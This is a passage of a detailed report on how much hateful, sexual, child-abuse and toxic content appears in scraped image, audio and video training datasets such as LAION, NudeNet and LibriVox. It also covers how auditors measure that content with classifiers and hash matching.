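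The rise could also be an artefact of the classifier. If pysentimiento's false positive rate were 0.046 points higher on the larger dataset, that alone would produce the entire difference. A larger share of slogan T-shirts in that dataset might raise the rate that much. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how the tool's accuracy varies between topics or varieties of English. They published their data on the 16 million sampled captions and asked others to try different classifiers, such as Detoxify and Google's Perspective API.

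Even if size were the cause, two datasets are too few to establish how the HCR changes with size, so they can't support the "scaling laws" in the preprint's title. For a dataset of 12 billion pairs, a straight line through the two results predicts an HCR of 0.58%, while a curve that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size predicts 0.39%.

Birhane and colleagues also caution that web pages are not independent samples, because they link to one another and share content. The intervals in the table still hold, since a random draw from a fixed list gives a fair estimate even if many entries resemble each other. But this dependence is a good reason not to assume that the next billion pairs will resemble those already collected.

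### Image tags and hateful captions

The audit scored only captions, but Birhane and colleagues also compared those scores with LAION's NSFW scores for the images in LAION-2B-en. The correlation between an image's NSFW score and its caption's hatefulness score was 0.227, so the image score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the caption score. The correlation was 0.215 for targeting and 0.076 for aggression.

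The link is much stronger at the extremes. Among images with an NSFW score of at least 0.5, the level LAION recommends for filtering, 6.25% had hateful captions, about 26 times the 0.24% rate among images with lower scores.

Most hateful captions still belong to images that pass the filter, because the classifier flags only about 3% of images. Removing the flagged images would lower the rate of hateful captions from 0.344% to 0.24%. This fall of about 30% is twice the relative rise between the two datasets. Between 56% and 69% of the hateful captions would remain, depending on which published figures one combines, which is more than five million in LAION-2B-en.

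LAION-400M has only three labels for its images ("unlikely", "unsure" and "NSFW"), so the team could not repeat the analysis there. It is therefore unclear whether filtering both datasets by image would shrink or widen the gap between them. Filtering should shrink the rise if pornography accounts for much of it.

### Sexual content in images

Builders of several scraped datasets have reported what share of their images are sexual, but most of the figures are not comparable. *mOSCAR* (2024) describes a multilingual collection of web documents with images. Its builders ran two NSFW detectors and removed every document that contained a flagged image.

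| Dataset | How the builders obtained the figure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Hand check of 3,456 pairs | 0.35% |
| LAION-400M | Automatic tags on the same pairs | 2.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | Newer classifier, score above 0.5 | 2.9% |
| LAION-5B, other languages | Same classifier | 3.3% |
| LAION-5B, language not identified | Same classifier | 3% |
| mOSCAR | Images in documents removed after two detectors | 0.5% |
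| MONET | Images removed by any of three detectors | 1.0% |

Part of the eightfold difference in measured sexual content between LAION-400M (0.35%) and LAION-2B-en (2.9%) comes from false alarms in the second figure. The first was checked by hand. LAION's newer classifier was right 96.1% of the time on a test set of 3,000 images, half of them unsafe. Unsafe images are far rarer on the web, so a larger fraction of its flags there is likely to be wrong. The LAION-5B announcement also warns that the 2.9% figure may be too high.

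The three LAION-5B figures come from one classifier at one threshold, so they allow a rough image-based comparison at two sizes. The classifier flagged 2.9% of the 2.32 billion pairs in the English part. Weighting all three parts by size gives about 3.1% for the full dataset of 5.85 billion. The flagged share rose by about 6% in relative terms, while the number of flagged images rose from 67 million to 180 million. All of the growth came from adding pairs whose captions were not identifiably English, which the builders selected with a different CLIP model and a lower similarity threshold. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a larger English scrape would contain.

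Hand checks are a sounder basis for comparing datasets. In mOSCAR, 63.4% of 1,000 removed images were NSFW when checked by hand. Some of the others were presumably harmless pictures from the same documents. None of 1,000 kept images were NSFW, so up to about 0.3% of all the kept images could still be. Together these figures imply that between 0.3% and 0.6% of the images were NSFW before the removal. The interval for LAION-400M is almost the same, at 0.2% to 0.6%. There is therefore no sign that mOSCAR, the newer dataset, is worse, though samples this small could miss a doubling.

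*MONET* checked its filtered images by looking up the 100 pictures in the dataset most similar to a small set of known NSFW images, and found no further harmful content. Such a search can find clusters of missed images that resemble the examples, but it cannot estimate the share of harmful content because it does not sample the dataset at random.

### Audits and replies since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the caption comparison with a third dataset size or a second classifier. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of the model LAION uses to select attractive images, still cites the earlier audit for the claim that captions in the two LAION datasets "often contain hate speech". The classifier flagged only about one caption in 300, so "often" is a strong word.

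Some later work covers newer datasets, but at one size each. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Alam, Kanjula and colleagues (2025) examined both the images and the text used to train LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, and removed 7,531 toxic image-text pairs. *LlavaGuard* (2024) introduces models that judge the safety of images directly and applies them to several existing datasets. One image labelled "bath tub" mainly showed explicit nudity.

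One of the datasets examined with LlavaGuard is the 12-million-pair version of Conceptual Captions. Running LlavaGuard on the original three million pairs as well would allow a second comparison between two sizes, this time of images. The larger version was also filtered more loosely, so this comparison, like the first, couldn't separate the effect of size from that of filtering.

CommonPool is the largest newer dataset with published figures on harmful captions. Its builders ran Detoxify on a million captions from Common Crawl. At their threshold of 0.1, it flagged 0.3% as attacks on someone's identity, 1.0% as sexually explicit and 1.4% as insults. The builders then discarded the flagged captions. These rates are not comparable with the HCR because the classifier, categories and threshold all differ.

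Hong and colleagues found 211 explicit captions among some 400,000 samples, and from these they estimate that CommonPool still contains between 6.3 and 7.2 million. They call this a substantial lower bound because they read only English captions from websites in an NSFW category. They also estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 would pass a CLIP filter, but that estimate is based on only eleven captions. Accounting for sampling error widens the range to about 180,000 to 630,000.

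CommonPool comes in several sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. The smaller versions are random samples of the larger ones, so comparing them would not show whether scaling with scraped data raises the share of harmful content.

The harmful share also depends on the unit of measurement. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe cite a study that found hate speech in 4% to 5% of its sample of Common Crawl text, more than ten times the HCR of LAION's captions. Captions in LAION-2B-en average 67 characters, so they have far less room for an abusive sentence than a web page does. A dataset of long captions or whole documents could have a much higher harmful share than one of short captions, even if both came from the same websites.

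LAION's published responses to criticism deal mainly with images. After the 2021 audit, it improved the tagging of inappropriate images for LAION-5B. It said it had kept racist, abusive and sexually explicit samples for safety researchers to study, and that nobody should put a model trained on the unfiltered dataset into production. In 2024 it released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, after researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in the original. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) puts the revised dataset at about 5.5 billion pairs, and LAION says removing the affected links did not significantly change the dataset's size. If the revision left most of the other captions in place, their HCR has probably changed little.

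Practical obstacles may help explain why nobody has repeated the comparison. LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, the year of the audit, and many developers no longer disclose what they train on. Birhane and colleagues also point out that auditing a large dataset takes more resources than assembling one. Storing LAION-2B-en with its images takes 6.2 terabytes, although a caption audit needs only the 321 gigabytes of metadata.

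CommonPool would allow a cleaner test than the LAION releases did, because it includes image-caption pairs that have not been through a CLIP filter and lists a match score for each. Hong and colleagues report more than two million downloads, so access is not a problem. To isolate the effect of looser filtering, an auditor could lower the minimum match score in steps and measure the harmful share of captions and images at each step. The auditor could then hold the minimum score fixed and add more Common Crawl snapshots to see whether a larger crawl raises that share.

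## Child abuse images found in training data

Investigators have found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in several scraped image collections, including LAION-5B. Known CSAM makes up less than one in a million of LAION-5B's images, a share thousands of times smaller than that of hateful captions. The number of images still matters because each new copy keeps the record of a crime in circulation.

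Most researchers cannot check a dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by looking at the images, because possessing CSAM is a crime in the US and most other countries, and viewing a web image means downloading it. David Thiel, who led the best-known search of LAION-5B, said in an interview that people had suspected for some time that the dataset contained CSAM, but they could not legally look for it and would have had to report anything they found (Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, 2023). Researchers therefore rely on a few child-protection organisations whose staff view the material. The main ones are the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

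### How hash matching works

These organisations compile the lists of fingerprints, or hashes, that auditors and companies use in their searches. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding it to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which choose whether to use them.

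Exact, or cryptographic, hashes such as MD5 depend on every bit of a file, so false matches are extremely rare. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarise the visible pattern of a picture. Software measures the distance d between two perceptual hashes and declares a match if it is small enough:

match if d(h₁, h₂) ≤ t

Raising the limit t catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

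Matching works because abuse images circulate for years. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, fewer than half were unique. But an auditor will miss images that are not on a list or whose links no longer work. The number of images an auditor finds is therefore a product of several fractions:

images found = images in the dataset × fraction scanned × fraction on a list × fraction of those that match

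If 70% of a dataset's links still work, half of its abuse images are on a list of known abuse images, and 90% of those match when scanned, an auditor who scans every working link will find about 32% of the abuse images. The real number is then about three times the number found. The number found is a lower bound only if someone has confirmed the matches, because loose perceptual matching can produce far more false alarms than real hits.

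### LAION-5B and its cleaned version

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined perceptual and cryptographic hash matching with software that recognises probable abuse images not yet on any list. He was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology. His team sent links to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched and fingerprinted the images. The team then passed the hits to the Canadian centre for checking. The Stanford researchers did not view any abuse images, as IT World Canada reported.

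The service accepted only five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, so the team used the service on only a selected part of the dataset.

Gizmodo reported that the search found 3,226 suspected items, and 404 Media reported that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The other two-thirds may include more abuse images, because the Canadian centre could not always confirm a match and reviewers could not judge the age of everyone pictured.

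About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If abuse images were equally common behind dead and working links, the real total would be about 43% higher than the number found. Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other content, and guessed that the real total was two to five times what his team had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had computed hashes of the original images in early 2023 to guard against anyone inserting false images into the dataset. LAION compared these with 16.2 million hashes from the British and Canadian organisations and another 3,114 from Thiel, without opening any of the links. It found and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

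LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says that this figure refutes claims of many thousands. The bound is roughly right for exact copies of listed images, but it does not refute the higher claims, because the matching missed altered copies and every image that was not on a list.

LAION also argues that about 1,228 of the matched links were probably dead by December 2023. Images behind dead links can't be downloaded now, but developers who downloaded the dataset earlier may have trained models on them. Removing the images from a later version does not change models already trained. Thiel also warned that a model can generate such material by combining what it has learned from other pictures.

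### Hundreds of images in a small dataset

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's 2025 analysis of NudeNet, a dataset that researchers use to train nudity detectors, found a far higher share. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images of concern among more than 700,000, found through image matching followed by manual review. More than 120 of them show victims whom child-protection organisations have identified or already know of. The total also includes suspected abuse images and other harmful pictures of minors, a broader definition than the Stanford count used.

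At the rate LAION found in its own dataset, 700,000 random images would have only about a 23% chance of containing even one match. NudeNet's high share is probably due to its sources. Its images came from social media, image-hosting services and pornographic websites, whereas LAION-5B also contains vast numbers of product photographs and other everyday pictures. A collection of nude pictures from sources like NudeNet's can easily include teenagers its builder mistook for adults and images uploaded without the subject's consent.

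A small dataset can also spread widely. NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The centre examined 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. It searched the dataset only for abuse images it had seen before, so there may be more than it found.

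### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, through which US companies must report suspected CSAM they become aware of. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and about 1.5 million in 2025. Newspapers first took these figures at face value, as a sharp rise in abuse images made by AI.

Amazon filed about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Almost all of them came from scans of outside data that Amazon had collected to train its models, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story from January. None concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* attributes part of the confusion to the reporting form, where companies tick the same "Generative AI" box whether they have found an old photograph in training data, a newly generated image or a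 user's request for one.

Amazon also told Bloomberg that it had set its detector to an "over-inclusive" threshold, which produced many false positives. In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who was investigating how companies report child exploitation, Amazon (2026) said human reviewers had checked the 1,098,047 detections from 2025 and confirmed only 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

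Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned five billion, the detector wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 4,600, a low error rate for most purposes. But only one item in 1.1 million was confirmed CSAM, so there were about 250 false alarms for every confirmed item. For half of the flags to be correct, Amazon would have had to cut the false positive rate to about one in a million.

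Other companies scan their training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported potential CSAM, while Anthropic said its scans had led to no reports. An NCMEC official described the reports from companies other than Amazon as "a handful". But NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data apart from Amazon's. That is nearly three times Amazon's confirmed number, though the two figures are hard to compare because NCMEC does not give the share of these reports that human reviewers confirmed.

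Amazon's 2025 reports initially lacked the information that NCMEC needed to trace the images or have them taken down. Amazon later supplied web addresses for confirmed images where it could. By August 2026, people were checking Amazon's detections before it reported them, and its reports included the source addresses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

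### More scraping or more scanning?

The rise in Amazon's reports mainly reflects how the company scanned and reported, and cannot show that its training data became worse. Its AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, the year it set up the reporting channel, and about 36 times as many in 2025. Almost all of the 2025 reports were false alarms. Amazon has not published how many of the 2024 reports were correct or how many items it scanned in each year. Human review is now in place, so the 2026 total should be far lower, even if the data is no cleaner.

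Scanning has also become more common across the industry. A data scientist at Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, told Bloomberg that there had been "a big shift" over the previous year in the number of people asking for help cleaning datasets. Companies may well have scraped more too, but counts of reports cannot distinguish the effect of more scraping from that of more scanning.

Dividing the number of images found by the size of the dataset helps only when the search methods are similar:

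| Dataset and type of count | Items | Images or links found | Per billion items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, confirmed by outside organisations | 5.85 billion | 1,008 | 172 |
| LAION-5B, exact matches to hash lists | 5.85 billion | 2,236 | 382 |
| LAION-5B, suspected by Stanford | 5.85 billion | 3,226 | 551 |
| NudeNet, known or suspected, broader definition | 700,000 | about 680 | about 970,000 |
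| Amazon's 2025 scans, confirmed by Amazon | "billions" | 4,376 | unknown |

The three figures for LAION-5B alone differ by a factor of three, so a threefold difference between two datasets would mean little. The gap between LAION-5B and NudeNet is far too large to explain this way. Even if only the 120 images of identified or known victims count, NudeNet's rate is about 450 times LAION-5B's exact-match rate. Amazon's rate would equal LAION-5B's exact-match rate if the company had scanned 11.5 billion items, and would be nearly six times as high if it had scanned two billion.

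The closest thing to a fair test of scaling is a comparison within LAION-5B, because LAION reported its matches separately for the English part and the rest. The Canadian centre's list matched 459 images among the 2.32 billion English pairs, or 198 per billion. In the full dataset, which is about 2.5 times as large, it matched 1,129, or 193 per billion. The difference in rates is well within sampling error. With Thiel's list, the rate fell from 340 per billion in the English part to 293 in the full dataset, but his team had not searched the dataset evenly.

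On this evidence, adding other languages raised the number of known abuse images roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, so their share stayed about the same. The comparison could miss a rise in that share if the Canadian list covers English-language websites better than those in other languages. It also doesn't show what happens when a builder loosens a filter or crawls more of the English-language web.

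Growth at a constant share still makes it more likely that a dataset contains at least one such image. If a fraction p of web images is CSAM and a builder draws N at random, the chance is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

At a rate of 382 child abuse images per billion, a scrape of 1.8 million images has a 50% chance of containing at least one, and a scrape of 7.8 million has a 95% chance. The chance would be somewhat lower if abuse images cluster on the same websites, and higher if some are missing from the hash lists. Anyone who scrapes tens of millions of images from the open web without screening them should therefore expect to collect some child abuse images.

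## Harmful speech, sound and video in scraped collections

Nobody appears to have measured the harmful share of a scraped audio dataset at two sizes, as Birhane and colleagues did for image captions. The published audits instead compare audio datasets of different origins. In these comparisons, the harmful share depends more on what people say than on how the recordings were collected. Readings of old books, for example, contain more harmful speech than celebrity interviews from YouTube. Nobody appears to have published a harmful share for the large video training sets.

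### Nine audio datasets under one classifier

Agnew and colleagues classed about 30% of the 175 audio datasets they surveyed as scraped, but their labelling rules could make this figure too high or too low. They counted a dataset as scraped if any part of it was scraped. They labelled a direct subset of another dataset "augmented", even if the parent came from the web, and about 17% of the datasets received this label.

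The team then audited nine of the largest and most used datasets. They ran the transcripts through pysentimiento, the classifier behind the Hate Content Rate (HCR). AudioSet's own transcripts were poor, so the team used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to make new ones for a sample of just over 50,000 clips. They also used it to transcribe the songs in two music collections. The classifier flagged about 1–3% of the English content in each dataset.

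The table gives the team's size estimates for eight of the nine datasets. The ninth, the Lakh MIDI Dataset, contains musical notation and lyrics but no recordings.

| Dataset | Source | Hours in English | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaSpeech | YouTube, podcasts and audiobooks | 8,255 | 9,999 |
| Free Music Archive | Online music archive | 4,698 | 5,920 |
| AudioSet | YouTube | 3,860 | 5,790 |
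| Common Voice | Volunteers reading sentences | 3,507 | 27,931 |
| Jamendo | Online music site | 1,806 | 2,750 |
| WavCaps | AudioSet and three sound libraries | 1,547 | 1,666 |
| LibriVox | Volunteers reading old books | 916 | 1,000 |
| VCTK | Speakers reading newspaper sentences | 42 | 44 |

GigaSpeech has almost 200 times as much English audio as VCTK, but their flagged shares differ by a factor of three at most. If 1–3% of each dataset is flagged, GigaSpeech would contain 83 to 248 hours of flagged speech, and VCTK about one hour at most.

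This result doesn't rule out a modest rise in the harmful share with size. The HCR rose by about 15% between two LAION datasets that differed 5.6-fold in size. At that pace, a 200-fold increase in size would make the HCR about 1.55 times as high, a rise that would fit easily between 1% and 3%.

The audit also leaves out the two largest speech datasets in the survey, which together account for almost nine-tenths of the speech hours the team documented. VoxPopuli has 400,000 hours of recordings from the European Parliament, but only a small fraction of them have transcripts. Spotify withdrew its 100,000-hour podcast dataset in December 2023.

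The 1–3% range is three to ten times the HCR of LAION's captions. People address one another in speech and song lyrics, which gives them far more opportunity for insults and threats than a short caption does, so this difference does not show that audio datasets are that much worse.

The classifier also flags material that few people would call hateful. An earlier version of the audit lists ten randomly chosen AudioSet transcripts that the classifier had flagged as hateful. They include "do this without killing us", "You're despicable" and a remark about a woman pulling someone's hair. Others contain insults, crude sexual lyrics or a single swear word, but none attacks an ethnic or religious group. Ten examples are too few to estimate the false positive rate, but they suggest that the flagged share is well above the share of strictly defined hate speech.

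That version covered seven datasets, without GigaSpeech and WavCaps, and reported a flagged share of about 1% in each. The wider range in the final version could come from adding those two datasets or from a change in the estimates.

### Slurs in old books

Agnew and colleagues also counted profane words. The Free Music Archive, GigaSpeech and LibriVox had by far the most, including many thousands of racist and anti-gay slurs. The team suggests that LibriVox contains slurs because most of its books are about a century old.

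LibriVox contains more profane words than Common Voice, although Common Voice has nearly four times as much English audio. The rate per hour must therefore be at least four times as high in LibriVox, so size does not explain its high count. Both datasets consist of volunteers reading aloud, so the difference probably comes from the text they read.

Many speech models train on LibriVox. It or a dataset derived from it appeared in 35 of the 59 speech papers in the survey. A developer who used "clean" audiobooks instead of YouTube would avoid some kinds of harmful speech but could end up with more racial slurs.

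### Eight speech datasets compared

A larger labelling effort supports this conclusion. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 296,717 clips from eight English speech datasets for toxic material. Two AI models classified each clip by whether it was harmful, the kind of harm, and whether the harm lay in the words or the voice. People lightly checked the labels the models agreed on and decided the rest.

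| Dataset | Content | Clips | Toxic clips | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (part) | LibriVox audiobooks | 33,862 | 2,189 | 6.5% |
| LJSpeech | LibriVox audiobooks, one reader | 13,100 | 744 | 5.7% |
| MELD | Scenes from the sitcom *Friends* | 13,847 | 718 | 5.2% |
| IEMOCAP | Actors performing emotional scenes | 10,039 | 439 | 4.4% |
| TIMIT | Speakers reading set sentences | 6,300 | 194 | 3.1% |
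| VoxCeleb1 | Celebrity interviews from YouTube | 153,516 | 4,567 | 3.0% |
| Common Voice (part) | Volunteers reading sentences | 21,796 | 367 | 1.7% |
| VCTK | Speakers reading newspaper sentences | 44,257 | 703 | 1.6% |

Whether scraped speech appears more toxic than curated capture depends on how the LibriVox audiobooks are classified. If they count as scraped, 3.8% of scraped clips are toxic, compared with 2.1% of clips that people recorded for a dataset. If they count as curated, the shares are 3.2% for scraped clips and 3.6% for curated ones. Without the audiobooks, the shares are 3.2% and 2.1%, but only two scraped datasets remain, one of them drawn from a sitcom.

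Recordings made specifically for a dataset can also contain harmful speech by design. IEMOCAP's creators had actors perform angry scenes to get examples of strong emotion, and its toxic share is higher than that of the YouTube interviews. *DeToxy* (2021), an early collection of toxic speech, ran a text classifier over the transcripts of many open datasets and kept those with at least 10% of utterances flagged. LibriSpeech and TIMIT fell below that threshold. The datasets that passed included Switchboard, a set of telephone calls between recruited strangers, and MSP-Improv, in which actors improvise scenes.

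Larger datasets do not have a higher toxic share in Ba and colleagues' figures. Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between number of clips and toxic share is −0.33, so larger datasets tend to have a slightly lower share. With only eight datasets, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about two times in five. The clip counts are also a poor measure of size for LibriSpeech and Common Voice, because the team labelled only part of each.

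The team used the "delta" of Common Voice version 21, which contains only the clips added since version 20. Labelling the version 20 clips in the same way would show whether Common Voice became more or less toxic as it grew. Common Voice is curated capture, so the result could serve as a baseline for scraped datasets.

The toxic share can vary widely within one dataset. In the 100-hour training portion of LibriSpeech, 6.8% of clips are toxic, compared with 4.7% in the development and test portions. This relative difference of 45% is three times the rise between the two LAION datasets, even though all three LibriSpeech portions come from the same library and went through the same process. It probably arises because one violent or racist book supplies many clips, which makes the effective sample size closer to the number of books than to the number of clips. An auditor comparing two releases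 of an audio dataset would therefore need to sample many books, speakers or channels, not just many clips.

### What counts as toxic speech

Ba and colleagues define toxicity broadly, including sarcasm, horror, death, and politically or religiously sensitive topics. Violence is the largest single label, with 2,372 of the 9,921 toxic clips. One of their examples is a LibriSpeech clip labelled "Racial Discrimination, Slavery", though a passage on that subject may condemn slavery rather than express racism.

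Counting only personal abuse, threats and discrimination reduces the number of toxic clips from 9,921 to 2,115, and the overall share from 3.3% to 0.7%. The ranking of the eight datasets might also change, because old novels contain a lot of death and religion. The team released its labels and the source of each clip, so anyone could repeat the comparison for abuse alone.

The counts probably miss some toxic clips. Clips that both AI models classified as harmless usually got a light check at most, and related models detect toxic speech poorly. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a successor to one of the two screening models, detected 29% of the toxic clips in DeToxy's test set. Qwen2-Audio, from which the other was developed, detected 7%. Two experts later labelled the clips in the finished collection and agreed well with each other, but that collection appears to include only about 9,900 of the 286,796 clips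 classified as harmless. If the models missed more toxic speech in spontaneous interviews than in clearly read audiobooks, YouTube's real share could be higher than the table shows.

An audit of transcripts cannot detect harm that lies only in the voice, such as a threatening tone or sexual moaning. This seems to be a small problem in these eight datasets. Excluding the synthetic clips that the team added, about 320 (3%) of the 9,824 toxic recordings in the finished collection were toxic through the voice alone. However, the labelling scheme included voice-only harm in just three categories: sarcasm, horror and sexual content. The proportion could also be much higher in recordings of online games or livestreams, where people shout at one another.

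Auditing transcripts could also overstate the toxicity of datasets that mention more demographic groups, because text classifiers are disproportionately likely to wrongly flag samples that mention such groups. According to *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), which reported this bias, classifiers with access to the speech itself are less prone to it, especially on ambiguous samples. Datasets differ in which groups they mention. In Agnew and colleagues' audit, only GigaSpeech and Common Voice contained every identity word on the team's list.

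### LAION-Audio-XL

None of these audits covers scraped audio at the scale it reached in November 2026. *LAION-AUDIO-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1.48 billion audio samples, reduced to 365 million samples with captions. The final dataset contains 1.39 million hours of audio, about fifty times as much as Common Voice. LAION's earlier audio dataset had 634,000 samples and 4,300 hours.

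YouTube supplied 1.18 billion of the original samples, or 80%. The team took the sound from 32.66 million videos whose uploaders had chosen a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse, and cut it at silences. Other samples came from audio files linked in Common Crawl's archive. The first round of searching found about 3.3 billion links, 423 million of them distinct. The rest of the samples came from existing datasets and other web collections. There were 425 sources in total, including 316 academic datasets.

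The builders first removed silent, broken and duplicate recordings, and any that appear in their test benchmarks, which left 1.28 billion samples. A classifier then sorted these into 3,718 kinds of sound, and the builders kept 500 million, removing a larger share of the common kinds than of the rare ones. Finally, they dropped everything longer than 30 seconds. AI models wrote captions for the samples that had none.

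No step in this account measures or removes harmful content, so the harmful share of LAION-Audio-XL is unknown. If 1–3% of its speech were toxic, as in Agnew and colleagues' audit, it would contain roughly 6,000 to 19,000 hours of toxic speech. This is only an illustration, because LAION-Audio-XL has a different mix of sources from the audited data.

The selection step could have raised or lowered the harmful share. Speech made up 75% of the samples before selection and 45% of the final dataset. If most harmful audio is speech, this shift alone would have cut the harmful share by about 40%. But the builders also protected recordings with expressive emotions, which may include a lot of shouting and abuse. They kept about 39% of all samples, so if they kept 60% of the harmful ones, the harmful share would have risen by about half.

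LAION-Audio-XL would allow a much better test of scraping than the existing audits. Its builders are releasing captions, metadata and links for the audio they crawled, and the audio where the licence allows. An auditor could draw random samples from the YouTube, Common Crawl and academic parts and run the same classifier on each. Comparing the first round of Common Crawl links with later ones would show whether a longer crawl finds more harmful material. A random sample of 10,000 clips would estimate a share of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.15%, a relative increase similar to the one between the LAION datasets, would take about 74,000 clips in each sample, and more if many clips come from the same video.

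The auditor would have to transcribe the speech, because the captions are a poor substitute for a transcript. For each sample, the AI models wrote one caption averaging 12 words and another averaging 29. A caption might describe an angry man shouting in a street without repeating the slur he used.

The builders of LAION-Audio-XL have good reason to keep scraping, because models trained on it kept improving at speech and music tasks as training increased. The team argues for still more data. Wijngaard and colleagues cite recent models that companies trained on private collections of more than 100 million hours, at least seventy times the length of LAION-Audio-XL. Outsiders cannot audit these collections, and smaller ones are often closed too. Agnew and colleagues counted 77 proprietary datasets in recent audio papers, 61 of which the developers had not released.

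### Whisper's invented passages

The best-known harmful behaviour of a speech model trained on a huge collection is that Whisper sometimes invents text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the model as it stood in 2023 and found that roughly 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for instance because they described violence or made false claims about people. At those rates, about one transcript in 260 would contain a harmful invention.

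Koenecke and colleagues compared groups of speakers, not models trained on different data, so their study doesn't show whether the 680,000 hours of audio OpenAI used to train Whisper caused the problem. They found that Whisper invented more text when speakers paused for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do, which suggests that silence triggers the inventions. Whisper writes a transcript by predicting one piece of text after another, and when there is little speech to transcribe, it can continue with plausible text that nobody said.

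The training data may still influence the false text that Whisper adds to transcripts. If the model had never trained on violent text, it would presumably produce less of it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not disclosed where the audio came from. Testing it would require training the same model on two collections of equal size with different shares of harmful content, then comparing the transcripts of the same silent recordings. A second pair, with equal shares of harmful content but different sizes, would show whether scale matters. The 2023 results cannot be used to estimate the error rates of current speech models.

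Text that Whisper invents matters for Agnew and colleagues' audit, which used Whisper to transcribe AudioSet and two music collections. If 0.4% of those transcripts contained harmful invented text and the classifier flagged every one, they would account for up to 0.4 percentage points of the 1–3% flagged. The rate could be higher in AudioSet, where many clips contain engines, animals or music but no speech. Volunteers' readings do not have this problem because they come with the text being read. Transcription errors could therefore explain part of any gap between scraped and read speech.

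### Video without measurements

Video datasets have grown as fast as audio datasets. WebVid, once a standard training set for video models, has about ten million clips from a stock-footage site. Panda-70M and InternVid have tens or hundreds of millions of clips cut from YouTube videos. LAION-BVD, released in August 2026, contains ten million hours of video. No published audit appears to measure the share of harmful content in any of these datasets, or in OpenVid, a smaller collection of clips selected for visual quality.

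A visual quality filter can't replace a safety filter. OpenVid scores clips on qualities such as sharpness, attractiveness and smooth motion. A professionally shot violent or pornographic scene can score well on all of these, while a blurry home video of a birthday party may score poorly.

Measuring WebVid and Panda-70M with the same classifier would not isolate the effect of size, because the datasets come from different sources. WebVid's clips come from a stock-footage company, which sells to advertisers and film-makers and so has a commercial reason to screen what it accepts. Panda-70M's clips come from YouTube, which takes uploads from anyone and removes those that break its rules. A higher harmful share in Panda-70M would probably reflect this difference. Comparing random samples of YouTube videos from a small and a large scrape would be more informative.

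Studies of harmful videos on platforms are only a rough guide to what a scrape contains, because most examine what users see. Saffari and Pierri found that searching TikTok usually produced a much higher harmful share than scrolling. A dataset builder may collect neither the videos users find by searching nor those they see while scrolling. Agnew and colleagues listened to samples from AudioSet and found that many clips were over ten years old, had fewer than 1,000 views and would seldom reach anyone browsing YouTube now. Some showed children talking to the camera. A study of popular or recommended videos would miss almost all of this material.

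Another difference is that platform studies usually count whole videos, whereas training sets contain clips. LAION-Audio-XL's builders cut each YouTube video into 36 clips on average. If 1% of videos were harmful, and the harm in each were confined to three of its 36 clips, only 0.08% of clips would be harmful, a twelfth of the share for videos. But if harmful videos are longer than harmless ones, or harmful from start to finish, the share for clips could equal or exceed the share for videos. Gaming livestreams, for example, can run for hours and yield hundreds of clips each.

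A video audit would also need to examine pictures and sound together. A harmless-looking clip of a man at a desk can contain a racist speech, and a silent clip of an assault has nothing to transcribe. Current models are not reliable enough to do this without human checks, since the best one in Saffari and Pierri's tests agreed only moderately with native speakers. A practical audit could use a model to flag suspicious clips and have people check those along with a random sample of the rest.

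## Violent and unsafe movement in motion and robot data

De Matteis and colleagues searched two collections of human movement for violent clips. They flagged 7.7% of the clips in a studio-recorded collection and 14.9% in a larger one that comes partly from web video. This appears to be the only published comparison of its kind. The larger collection also has a greater share of sports and games clips, so we can't conclude that growth raised the violent share. No published study appears to measure the share of harmful content in robot data. Robots built on web-trained models have behaved in discriminatory and dangerous ways in tests, but those tests did not compare models trained on smaller and larger scrapes.

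### Counting violent clips by keyword

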